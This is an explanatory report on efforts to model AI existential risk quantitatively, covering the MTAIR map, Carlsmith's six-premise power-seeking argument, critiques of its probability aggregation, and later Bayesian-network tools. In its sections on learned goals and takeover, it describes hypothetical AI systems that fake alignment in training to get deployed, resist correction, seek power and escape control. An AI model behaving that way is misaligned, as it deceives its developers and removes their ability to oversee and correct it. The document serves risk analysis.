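The rule for choosing the date introduces two biases. The model takes the earliest date across several routes, which is likely to be one the modellers guessed too early. Within each route, it takes the later of the hardware and software dates, which is likely to be one they guessed too late. The team did not know which bias was larger and corrected for neither. It then averaged the resulting forecast with cruder ones based on trends in automation and the history of other technologies.

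### Takeoff in MTAIR's sense

The date and type of HLMI feed into four takeoff modules, which Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth describe in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021). They use "takeoff speed" to mean how fast the world economy grows after HLMI has matured. Davidson used it to mean the time AI takes to get from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks. That period mostly comes earlier, so a figure for one cannot be substituted for the other.

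One module covers discontinuity, a sudden large jump in ability around the time of HLMI. A jump is likely if the last missing piece makes everything else work, as with a brain simulation that is useless until it is nearly complete. Otherwise, the likelihood depends on how many breakthroughs remain, because Martin and Eth assume that all of them are about the same size. They count up to nine breakthroughs as few and more than a hundred as a huge number, but say they have not settled what counts as a breakthrough.

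The next module covers an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that progress becomes almost vertical over a wide range. This can happen through software if improvements do not become much harder, no ceiling is near, and the supply of intelligence is what limits research. It can also happen through hardware, if AIs that do research design better chips, which then run more of these AIs. The explosion may begin long after HLMI arrives.

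These answers determine how the economy grows. After an explosion, it doubles in shorter and shorter times until it meets physical limits; otherwise, it settles at a new steady rate. Martin and Eth estimate that rate by starting from the two earlier accelerations, farming and industry, which on their own suggest that the next economy would double every few days or weeks. They then adjust the figure up or down according to how easy it is to improve intelligence. GATE's 23% growth for 2027 would double output in a little over three years.

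The last module covers whether many projects will have HLMI of similar power or only a few. A jump favours concentration because one project will make it first, and high fixed costs also favour it. Easy copying of code and skills between systems spreads ability among more projects. Martin and Eth used the four outputs to summarise the public views of the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson, and the views of a sceptic.

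| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Ever faster, with no significant intermediate doublings | Ever faster, after doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| Many comparable systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

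Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about whether there will be a jump in capabilities, so a forecast of only whether an explosion occurs would miss this difference. In the map, a jump also makes it much more likely that one project leads.

### Learned goals and safety research

Training can produce a system with its own goal, which alignment researchers call a mesa-optimizer. Cottier and Shah compared this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that also pursue pleasure, even at the expense of having children. MTAIR's module on learned optimization estimates whether machine learning will produce mesa-optimizers and whether they will be deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned system performs well in training only to get its developers to deploy it, so that it can pursue a different goal. Deceptively aligned HLMI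 is more likely to be incorrigible, meaning that people cannot reliably correct it.

The map represents safety research as a set of nodes, one for the success of each research programme. The date of HLMI determines how much time the programmes have. Some aim to make systems that accept correction, and their success raises the chance that people can fix problems after HLMI arrives. Others aim to give a system the right goals on the first attempt. The team called this part of the map approximate because it was still working out how some programmes were supposed to reduce risk.

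### One path through the map

Takeoff affects the chance of catastrophe at two points. The first is a module called "Correct course as we go", which covers the chance to notice and repair dangerous behaviour in HLMI. Faster progress leaves less time for this, and a deceptive system makes the behaviour harder to notice. The module also includes the hopeful possibility that AI close to HLMI speeds up safety research more than everything else.

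The next node, misaligned HLMI, requires that HLMI arrives, that people cannot correct course, and that nobody has aligned it beforehand. The map then covers whether the leading project can gain a decisive strategic advantage. Faster growth widens the leader's margin, and rivals may give up or be absorbed. Governments, laws or other AI systems may still stop the leader. If they don't, the project must also choose to take power. A misaligned HLMI makes that choice if it seeks influence, either as a means to other goals or because training favoured influence-seeking systems. Catastrophe follows when a misaligned project has taken the advantage. The map ends at this point of no return because disasters could unfold in too many ways to model.

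The table puts invented probabilities on this path, assuming that HLMI arrives and that, for a given speed, the steps are independent.

| Step | Gradual takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot correct course | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Nobody aligned HLMI beforehand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| HLMI is misaligned (product of the two rows above) | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Leading project could gain a decisive advantage | 0.2 | 0.6 |
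| Misaligned HLMI seeks influence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Catastrophe by this path | 0.015 | 0.105 |

Fast takeoff makes the catastrophe seven times as likely, although no single step becomes more than three times as likely. The second row is the same in both columns because the team expected what happens after HLMI to have less effect on work done before it.

The table leaves out human intentions. An HLMI may obey the people who run the leading project, and they may order it to seize power. If their aims are bad enough, the map counts the result as the same catastrophe, so solving the technical problem would not remove this risk.

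### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive. The MTAIR team pointed out that Hitler took over Germany mostly by manipulating its politics, without first owning half its economy, and that Napoleon built his Grande Armée while conquering Europe. A project might therefore need much less than half the world's wealth to take over. The team used half of world output as an upper limit, reasoning that a project that produced more than everyone else combined would already have taken over without a fight.

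One submodule estimates whether a project could get that far by growth alone. It takes the project's size when it reaches HLMI, its growth rate afterwards, and its head start over rivals. If the head start is longer than the time the project needs to reach half of world output, economic takeover succeeds. The time needed is:

time = ln(rest of world's output ÷ leader's output) ÷ (leader's growth rate − rest's growth rate)

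The numbers that follow are invented, and both growth rates are continuous annual rates. Suppose the leader is 18 months ahead when takeoff begins but keeps only half of that lead, or nine months, because rivals copy its methods. The rest of the world grows by 3% a year.

| Leader's share of world output at HLMI | Doubles every year | Doubles every month | Doubles every three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
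| 1% | 6.9 years | 6.7 months | 4.6 months |
| 0.1% | 10.4 years | 10.0 months | 6.9 months |
| 0.01% | 13.9 years | 13.3 months | 9.2 months |

With nine months, the leader succeeds in three of the nine cases. It succeeds from 1% if it doubles every month, and from 1% or 0.1% if it doubles every three weeks. The growth rate matters more than the starting size, because starting ten times smaller adds only three or four doublings, whereas doubling half as often roughly doubles the total time.

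The result depends heavily on which growth model the rate comes from. At the "explosive" rate of 30% a year, a leader that started with 0.1% would need about 30 years to achieve economic takeover. Takeover is therefore a serious possibility at the speeds Martin and Eth consider, but hardly at the speeds economists argue about.

The team called its central assumption naive. The assumption is that the leader grows as fast as the whole economy after HLMI, but a single company can grow much faster than that. The test is also all or nothing, so a leader that had reached 40% of world output when its rivals caught up would fail it despite having enormous power. To allow for other ways of winning, the map has a separate node for the chance that a single HLMI gains a decisive advantage, which covers manipulation, seized resources and new technology.

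### Losing control without a winner

MTAIR's map includes a family of catastrophic outcomes, called loss of control, in which many HLMI systems gradually gain influence without any one project dominating. The team distinguished three types of loss of control.

| Type | What happens | Misaligned HLMI needed? | Society must depend on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | Systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want until civilisation goes irreversibly wrong | Yes | Probably |
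| Correlated automation failure | Many influence-seeking systems together take power from people | Yes | Probably |
| Extreme Moloch | People use AI to get what they want, and competition between them destroys most of what they value | No | No |

In a slow-rolling catastrophe, the stand-ins have to differ enough from human wishes to threaten humanity's future. For example, a company's systems might raise its reported profits every year while the conditions people need to live get steadily worse. Dependence matters because people who could still manage without AI could switch it off. Extreme Moloch, named after a god associated with child sacrifice, can happen even if every system does exactly what its owner intends, so better alignment research would not prevent it.

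Takeoff speed affects this family in two opposite ways. Faster growth makes society more dependent on AI, which makes the first two types more likely. It also makes a single winner more likely, and in the map, loss of control can happen only when there is no single winner. A faster takeoff could therefore reduce the chance of losing control in this sense while raising the total risk.

### What the team left out

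The MTAIR team says its map is not a causal model. Martin and Eth, for example, draw an arrow from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs still needed, because an early date suggests that few remain. If a user set a later date to represent a legal delay, the number of breakthroughs needed would rise, although the law would not make more of them necessary.

The team also thought the logic of the final modules was too binary. The map puts outcomes in separate boxes, though real outcomes would overlap, and it links causes to effects more rigidly than the team thought justified. It leaves out the possibility that people lose control temporarily and then regain it, and the possibility that some HLMI systems are aligned while others are not. These omissions matter for scenario writing because aligned systems might help contain misaligned ones, and a loss of control that people recover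 from could serve as a warning instead of ending in disaster.

### How far the numbers got

The team planned to collect probabilities from experts, put them into the map and run Monte Carlo simulations. Manheim (2021) explained in *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* why the team had not begun by asking for them. Asking when HLMI will arrive is little use if respondents mean different things by the term. Asking whether mesa-optimizers will emerge is harder still, because researchers dispute the definition and people who are not already worried about the problem may be unable to answer.

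He and two colleagues therefore worked on a method called pile sorting, borrowed from anthropology and sociology. An expert receives cards with terms from AI safety, groups them in whatever way seems useful, and explains the groups to an interviewer. Comparing different experts' groups should show where they think about the subject differently. The team had tried this on its own members but not yet on outside experts, and had not worked out how to summarise the results.

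Manheim also wanted the model to include what he called meta-uncertainties. These are reasons to doubt the whole calculation, such as the poor record of long-range forecasting or the chance that the map has the wrong structure. Suppose, as an invented example, that the map gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a user would otherwise have said 4%. Giving the two figures equal weight would produce 12%. The choice of weight could matter as much as anything inside the map, and experts on hardware or alignment are not especially qualified to choose it. Manheim thought the conceptual map might be more valuable than any numbers added to it.

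When a reader of the 2021 posts proposed an interactive version that would accept people's own numbers, Englander replied that the team had already built a dashboard for this but had not yet got to much of the quantitative part or to formal elicitation. The 2022 report describes an initial software version that can take in probability estimates, which falls short of a set of expert estimates.

Later work has mostly used the project's methods. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter about a successor project called AMTAIR, the MTAIR team's Analytica demonstration used the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's six-step argument about AI risk as its "inside view", the part that reasons through the steps to catastrophe. AMTAIR tries to automate turning written arguments into models. Its *Preface* credits the MTAIR team with showing that people could model such arguments formally,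 and describes doing so by hand as arduous.

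## Carlsmith's six-step argument as a calculation

The MTAIR team's map contained far more questions than the team had numbers for. When members of the project published a calculation, they based it on Carlsmith's argument, which has only six premises. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked whether AI systems might permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and gave a probability for each premise.

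Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It makes and carries out plans, and has a fairly accurate picture of what it could do with power over people. Power helps with almost any objective, so an APS system whose objectives differ from the ones its developers intended would have a reason to seek it.

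Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The third column gives the running product of these probabilities. The last column divides the final product by the running product in that row, which gives the probability of catastrophe if the premises up to and including that row are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | All premises so far | Chance of catastrophe from here |
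|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
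| 5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

An existential catastrophe, in this sense, is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. People could survive one.

Carlsmith gave premise 2 a probability of 80%, not higher, because collections of specialised systems might do the work that seems to need a planner. He gave premise 3 only 40% because he was unsure how often a system that would seek power once released would still look good enough to release. He expected ordinary testing to expose many faults, and developers to watch for deception. He gave premise 4 65% because, if premises 2 and 3 are true, less careful developers will be tempted to release such systems and others will feel pressure to follow. He gave premise 5 40% because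 a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than the end of human control.

He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note he added to the report gives only the new total. Many changes to the premises' probabilities would produce it, such as raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 57% each.

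Carlsmith also tried the lowest and highest figures he found reasonable for each premise, and the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind that day.

### The interactive model

Members of the MTAIR project built the six premises into a model in Analytica, the software they had used for their map, and published it online for anyone to change. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the article that introduces the model, supports this approach with the example of oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about how to dispose of the platforms. A shared model focused the discussion on particular assumptions, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on one plan.

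The model's front page has a slider for each premise and shows the running product, so two users can see at which premise their estimates diverge. It also contains other people's answers. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, had asked outside researchers to review his report. Carlsmith began posting the reviews in December 2021, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and later added more, including one by the forecaster Eli Lifland. In the questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, reviewers had to give only a loose sense of how likely they found some imprecisely worded claims.

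The reviewers' median total in the model is 9.15%, nearly twice Carlsmith's original figure. A few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept how he divided the problem.

To represent the spread of opinion, the model treats the reviewers' answers to each question as a sample from a larger population and fits a smooth curve to them, called a logit-normal distribution. It converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, and assumes that these follow a bell curve with the median and variance of the reviewers' log-odds. Converting back always gives a probability between 0 and 1. For instance, if the median is 40% and the standard deviation of the log-odds is 1.5 (an invented figure), about two-thirds of the distribution lies between 13% and 75%.

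A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value from each of the six curves, multiplies the six values together, and repeats this thousands of times. About one result in ten exceeds 15%, but half are below 1%.

The median estimate among the reviewers whose answers went into the simulation was 9.15%, yet the article interprets the curve as showing that half of experts would put the risk below 1%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the simulation draws the six values independently. A reviewer who is more worried than most about premise 3 may well be more worried about premise 5 too, but the simulation often combines one person's high answer with another's low one, producing many totals that no reviewer gave.

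The model also has a place for outside views, which judge a prediction by how similar predictions have fared instead of by its own reasoning. The article discusses five such considerations:

- Humans displaced other animals largely through intelligence, so a more intelligent "second species" might displace humans.
- Past arguments that humanity faced a catastrophe have often been wrong, partly because people mistake warnings for predictions and forget that others will act on them.
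- A claim that this century will be the most important in history starts from a low probability, unless today's rapid growth is itself a sign that something dramatic is near.
- Forecasts that nobody can check against events along the way have a poor record.
- Forecasters have often overestimated how far a new technology would change society.

These affect the calculation only through the user's judgement. The user reads them, judges how strongly they support the prediction of a catastrophe, and gives that judgement a weight relative to the six premises. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give outside views more influence than the default setting does.

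### Why the median falls and the mean does not

The model can also start from one person's six estimates and replace each with a distribution that represents their doubt about it. The MTAIR team also uses the word meta-uncertainty for this doubt. With Carlsmith's original figures and no meta-uncertainty, the total is 5%. As the team widened the distributions for all six premises, the median total fell to about 0.75%.

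A smaller example with invented numbers shows where the effect comes from. A catastrophe requires two things to happen, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The fourth column gives the risk of catastrophe for each pair of values. The last column is for a different problem, in which people survive only if two things go right, each with a probability that is again equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9.

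| First probability | Second probability | Chance of this pair | Risk if catastrophe needs both | Risk if survival needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.25** | **0.75** |
| **Median** | | | **0.09** | **0.91** |

If each probability were 0.5, the risk in the first problem would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Spreading the probabilities out lowers the median to 0.09, because the product is high only when both values are high. The mean stays at 0.25, because the rare result of 0.81 offsets the common low ones.

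The mean stays the same whenever the two quantities are independent. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the general rule, in which E stands for the mean and cov for the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

When x and y are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product is the product of the means. In the Analytica model, the mean of the product still falls slightly as the spread grows, because the team fixed each premise's median instead of its mean. A premise with a median of 95% has much more room to move down than up. If the standard deviation of its log-odds is 2 (an invented figure), its mean is only about 87%. The team notes that fixing the means would remove the fall.

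Someone deciding what to do needs the mean. A person who thinks the risk could be 0.01, 0.09 or 0.81, with the probabilities in the table, should accept the same bets on catastrophe as a person who is sure it is 0.25. The median instead describes a typical risk figure.

In the second problem, where survival needs both conditions, the same uncertainty raises the median risk from 0.75 to 0.91 and again does not change the mean. The direction in which the median moves depends on whether catastrophe or survival requires several things to happen together. It does not depend on how the premises are worded, since "APS systems will be affordable", at 65%, contains the same information as "APS systems will not be affordable", at 35%.

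### Froolow's argument

The article also discusses an essay by a writer under the pseudonym Froolow, who added this kind of uncertainty to Carlsmith's six premises and concluded that the risk is lower than most people concerned about AI believe. Froolow collected probabilities for a version of the premises from 42 people on forums where AI risk is a common topic. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The results averaged about 9.6%. Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% comes from averaging the logarithms of the odds instead. Froolow argues that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

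Froolow took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humanity has seen no alien civilisations. The usual calculation multiplies a series of factors, such as the fraction of planets on which life begins, and often predicts many civilisations. Sandberg and his co-authors showed that with realistic uncertainty about each factor, humanity has a substantial chance of being alone in the galaxy, even when the average number of civilisations is large. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* accepts this result but rejects the comparison with AI risk. Wider uncertainty makes it more likely that the number of civilisations falls below one, which would leave humanity alone. The probability of an AI catastrophe is a mean, however, and wider uncertainty doesn't change it.

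Froolow's own simulation therefore gives 9.6% as the figure to act on. Averaging log-odds is a reasonable way to combine several people's forecasts of a single event, but it gives the wrong answer when the goal is to average over possible worlds, weighted by their probability.

Drawing each answer independently also ignores that one person's answers may be related, as a commenter on the essay pointed out. Froolow then multiplied each respondent's own six answers together instead of mixing answers from different respondents. The average rose to about 17%, and the figure based on log-odds rose to about 2.3%. The two-factor example shows why. If one expert answers 0.1 twice and another answers 0.9 twice, their totals are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41. Mixing their answers gives an average of 0.25 and makes 0.09 the most common result, although neither expert's own answers multiply to 0.09.

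Part of Froolow's case survives these corrections. If research could show whether the true risk is low or high, people could choose their precautions to match. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard removes the whole risk in the first problem and costs a fifth as much as the catastrophe. Without more information it is worth buying, because its cost of 0.2 is less than the expected loss of 0.25. Someone who could first learn both probabilities would buy it only in the 0.81 case, which would cut the expected total loss from 0.2 to about 0.1. This argument only works if research can settle whether the risk is low or high. The spread of 42 people's opinions doesn't establish that it can, because people can disagree widely about something that further study won't resolve for decades.

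### Objections to the six premises

People who estimate a long chain of probabilities tend to make the total too low. Carlsmith discussed two reasons. It is hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so estimators may rate the later ones as less likely than they should. Many people are also reluctant to give a probability near 100%, so every extra premise pulls the total down. Raising each of his first five probabilities by a tenth of its value would increase the total from 5.1% to 8.3%.

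He replied that a short argument can hide the same conditions inside one vague premise, and that some events do require many things to happen. He also rewrote the argument with three premises: APS systems are feasible (65%), misaligned ones are easier to build and still attractive (35%), and deployed ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. He conceded that this is weak evidence, since he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

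A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong commercial incentives, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power. Carlsmith therefore described his total as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070.

A deeper disagreement is whether survival or catastrophe requires several things to all happen. The alignment researcher Nate Soares has listed things that he thinks must all go right for humanity to survive advanced AI. In an invented example with six things that each have a probability of 80%, the chance that all six happen is 26%. This is the chance of survival if all six must go right, but the chance of catastrophe if all six must go wrong. Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential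 risk?"*. He argues that Carlsmith's premises are about avoiding a catastrophe, when the goal should be to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that this makes readers' estimates of the risk too low.

The reply to Soares is that humanity never needed a complete plan to survive earlier dangers and often muddled through. Soares answers that AI is different because many groups are building it and any one of them could cause the disaster. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* treats the choice between the two structures as uncertain and suggests building a model of each. The workshop participants agreed. They thought that Carlsmith's version leans towards optimism, but that a version leaning towards pessimism would be no better. This seems right, because Soares's structure depends on strong views about how hard alignment is and how fast takeoff will be, and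 people who reject those views have little reason to adopt it.

The workshop participants also found that the later premises each cover several very different situations. If premise 3 holds, misaligned systems are likely to exist somewhere, but careful developers may also have built aligned APS systems that could help defend against them. MTAIR's earlier map also left out this mix of aligned and misaligned systems. Estimating premise 5 requires averaging over all the remaining possibilities. The table does this for three of them, with invented numbers.

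| World in which premises 1 to 4 are true | Share of such worlds | Chance that premise 5 follows |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems help with defence | 50% | 10% |
| Governments respond strongly, without aligned systems | 30% | 40% |
| Sudden takeoff leaves no time to respond | 20% | 90% |

The chance averages 35%, but it is only 10% in half of these worlds and 90% in a fifth of them. The obvious remedy is to estimate the chance separately for each kind of world. The participants also proposed splitting premise 3 into how likely developers are to build misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones.

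Premise 4 has a different fault, because a takeover might happen without a trillion dollars of damage. An AI system that people trust might gain resources legally until nobody could take them back, or a quiet coup might rely mostly on manipulation and economic pressure. Participants also asked whether money spent on defence should count as damage. Carlsmith again replies that his total is a lower bound, and here the correction may be small. Premises 1 to 3 are true and premise 4 false in 7.3% of cases. If a quiet takeover happened in a tenth of those (an invented share), the total would rise by 0.7 percentage points, which is within the point or two he allowed for. A person who thinks quiet takeover is the usual route needs a much larger correction, and would do better to replace premises 4 to 6 with one question about whether misaligned systems take over.

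### Using the six numbers in a scenario

A scenario writer can use the chain to decide which futures to describe. Carlsmith assigns about 5% to catastrophe, and his figures also divide up the other 95%. APS systems are not feasible by 2070 in 35% of cases, and nobody has strong incentives to build them in a further 13%. In 31% they are feasible and in demand, and making them safe enough is not much harder than making them unsafe. In 8%, AI systems seeking power cause more than a trillion dollars of damage and people then regain control. Carlsmith's figures make this recovery more likely than the catastrophe, so a set of scenarios that includes the catastrophe should probably include the recovery too.

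The chain also gives a starting probability for a story that begins partway through. By Carlsmith's original numbers, a story that opens after a trillion-dollar disaster has a 38% chance of ending in catastrophe. This figure is an average over every kind of disaster that would satisfy premise 4, so it should be lower for a story in which governments contained the damage within a week.

The only date in Carlsmith's six estimates is the 2070 deadline. A growth model could replace his 65% for premise 1, but only if the two definitions of advanced AI match, and they often don't. Raising the probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 to 100%, with his other estimates unchanged, gives a total of 7.9%. Takeoff speed is harder to add because it affects several premises. A fast takeoff leaves less time to correct failures, which would raise the probabilities of both premises 4 and 5.

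In a later essay, Froolow tried to add time to the chain by modelling it as a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and other disasters. Using dates from the same survey, this lowered the risk of catastrophe from AI outside human control from 9.8% to 6.7%, because researchers solved alignment first in some simulated histories. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. The model assumes that one discovery solves alignment permanently and that researchers need only time to make it, so these results mainly show that the order of events can matter a lot.

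The chain is also a poor guide to policy. Suppose a treaty halves the probability of premise 4. Multiplying gives a risk of 2.6% instead of 5.1%, but only if nothing else changes. If the treaty mainly prevented smaller incidents, the remaining ones would be worse on average. The probability of premise 5 might then rise from 40% to 60% (an invented figure), and the risk would be 3.9%. Writing this scenario requires deciding who signs the treaty, who ignores it and what they do next.

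*A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that such forecasts help policymakers more by showing which events precede a catastrophe than by giving an exact probability. The premises identify such events but include much less about how people would behave between them. A commenter on the MTAIR article suggested using technical models for the early premises, and asking experts or running wargames for questions about how governments and the public would respond.

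## Bayesian networks built from texts and for risk thresholds

AMTAIR, the successor to the MTAIR project, uses language models to do what the MTAIR team did by hand with Carlsmith's argument. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Valentin Meyer, 2025) explains how AMTAIR produces a Bayesian network from a written text.

### Turning prose into a network

AMTAIR first converts a document to plain text and picks out the passages that make an argument. In a first pass, a language model looks for causal claims in these passages, often marked by phrases such as "leads to" or "depends on", and writes them as an indented list with each cause beneath its effect. The software uses this list to write a question for each probability the network needs. In a second pass, the language model answers these questions, using the author's figures where there are any and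 inferring the rest from the wording. Where the text gives no basis for an answer, the software treats all the possible answers as equally likely. It then assembles the network and draws it on screen.

Meyer kept the passes separate so that a person can correct the structure before adding numbers. In his example passage, advanced AI leads to rapid self-improvement, which leads to systems that seek power, and these threaten humanity if nobody has solved alignment. The extracted list includes the development of advanced AI, an intelligence explosion, power-seeking and existential risk, but not alignment. Unless a person adds it, a scenario writer could not use this network to describe a world in which researchers solve alignment.

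AMTAIR produced a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows from Carlsmith's report, with more than 100 questions about probabilities. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of his argument's six premises, so the language model had to infer most of the answers. For example, it gave a 90% chance that developers deploy a possibly misaligned system if they have strong incentives and the system deceives them, and 30% if neither is true.

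Some numbers in the part of the network that Meyer prints contradict one another. The network gives a probability of 0.208 that humanity permanently loses power, and a probability of 0.95 that this is a catastrophe. Together these imply a risk of catastrophe of about 20%, but the network lists 5%. The 0.208 is probably the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises, while his figure for a permanent loss of power is 0.054. The language model seems to have attached a correct number to the wrong node. A three-node test network about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass similarly swaps the probability that the sprinkler is on, 32%, with the probability that the grass is wet. Software can avoid both mistakes by calculating overall probabilities from the conditional tables instead of asking a language model for them.

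### How the extraction compares with people's

Meyer asked two people with experience in formal logic and argument analysis, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, to build networks by hand from the same texts. One was a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how current AI might add to existential risk. According to the thesis chapter *AMTAIR*, the two agreed almost completely on the main nodes and arrows, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. For the paper's statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare", the chapter's view is that a reasonable reader could choose any probability from 0.4 to 0.7. Each person needed four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes.

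Meyer reports that AMTAIR found the same main chain of causes in Carlsmith's argument as the human extractors, and that its probabilities fell within the range of their interpretations. That range can be 30 points wide, so falling within it is weak evidence of accuracy. He gives no accuracy score and leaves systematic testing, with five to ten experts, to future work. His figure of 70–80% structural accuracy is a guess at the level that would make the tool useful.

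He also lists the kinds of writing that cause trouble: text that leaves out assumptions its usual readers share, nests one condition inside another, or uses words like "significant" for anything from 10% to 60%. The language model may also give a different structure each time it reads the same text. Meyer's instructions to the model treat this variation as useful, because agreement between repeated extractions suggests that the author's reasoning is clear, while disagreement suggests an ambiguity. A scenario writer can reasonably use AMTAIR to draft a list of causes, but should treat its probabilities as placeholders.

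This caution applies to policy calculations too. In one that Meyer sketches, compulsory safety certification cuts the chance that developers deploy a misaligned system from 70% to 10–20%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. Nearly all of that result comes from assuming that certification is 80–90% effective.

### Pilditch's network with dates

Toby Pilditch, who models complex reasoning problems and says he is not an expert on AI, built his network by hand. He objected that a chain of premises like Carlsmith's gives each event a single cause, when several causes usually combine to produce an event and one cause often affects several events. His network has eleven propositions. It borrows the idea from criminal law that a culprit needs means, motive and opportunity, and adds that someone must build the AI and people must have an incentive to use it.

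Five propositions have no parents. Pilditch gave each a probability for 2070, taking two from earlier studies and choosing the other three himself. He assumed a 65% chance that a workable design exists for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) able to plan and understand its situation, and a 65% chance that building one is affordable. He assumed a 20% chance that the systems around it, such as power grids and supply chains, give it enough leverage to cause a catastrophe. He also assumed a 40% chance that the people who deploy it fail to understand those systems, and a 50% chance that they fail to see how dangerous the AGI is.

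His central values for 2070 can be multiplied out as follows.

| Condition, given those above it | Probability |
|---|---|
| A workable design exists | 0.65 |
| Building it is affordable | 0.65 |
| The surrounding systems give it the means | 0.20 |
| It has a misaligned goal and can escape control | 0.47 |
| People build it and it causes a catastrophe | 0.40 |
| **All of these** | **0.016** |

The 0.47 reflects a shared cause, because both risks depend on whether the people deploying the AGI understand the surrounding systems. If they don't (probability 0.4), the AGI has a misaligned goal with probability 0.8 and can escape control with probability 0.8. If they do, both figures are 0.6. The probability that the AGI has a misaligned goal and can escape control is therefore 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.36, or about 0.47.

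The 0.40 depends mostly on whether people can see the danger. Pilditch put the chance that they want an AGI they know to be misaligned and uncontrollable at 1%, and the chance that they want one whose faults are hidden at 80%. On his central values, the risk is 0.2% if people always recognise the danger and 2.9% if they never do.

Pilditch also ran a Monte Carlo simulation of the network, with 10,000 runs for each year. The five starting probabilities rise linearly over time and become more uncertain. The average risk of catastrophe is 1.68% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, and 6.53% by 2100. If somebody has built an AGI by 2070, the risk by that year is 5.32%.

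The final node has five parents, and multiplying their overall probabilities as if they were independent would give a risk of about 0.5%, a third of the correct figure. This is mainly because four of the five need a workable design, so the calculation would count the 65% probability of one four times. Pilditch warned that ignoring structure makes predictions overconfident, and here doing so would make the risk look too small.

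The dates are less informative because each year's calculation is independent of the last, so an accident in 2040 has no effect on what people do in 2041. Pilditch marked whether each conditional probability came from logic, earlier studies or his own judgement, so a critic can easily see which ones to replace first. The probabilities for people's incentives, which strongly influence the result, come mostly from his own judgement.

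### Two methods for AI misuse

Researchers who assess the risks of current AI systems have more data, particularly on computer crime. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues compares two ways of using that data.

Malcolm Murray and colleagues set out a scenario-based method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applied it to hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They choose a type of attacker, target and technique, then break the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They use threat reports and past cases to set a baseline in which attackers make almost no use of AI, and record it as a Bayesian network. They then estimate how AI changes four quantities.

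| | Almost no AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups attempting the attack | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts by each group in a year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds at every step | 2% | 4.5% |
| Damage from each success | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Expected damage in a year | $40 million | $178 million |

Expected damage rises more than fourfold because the increases multiply.

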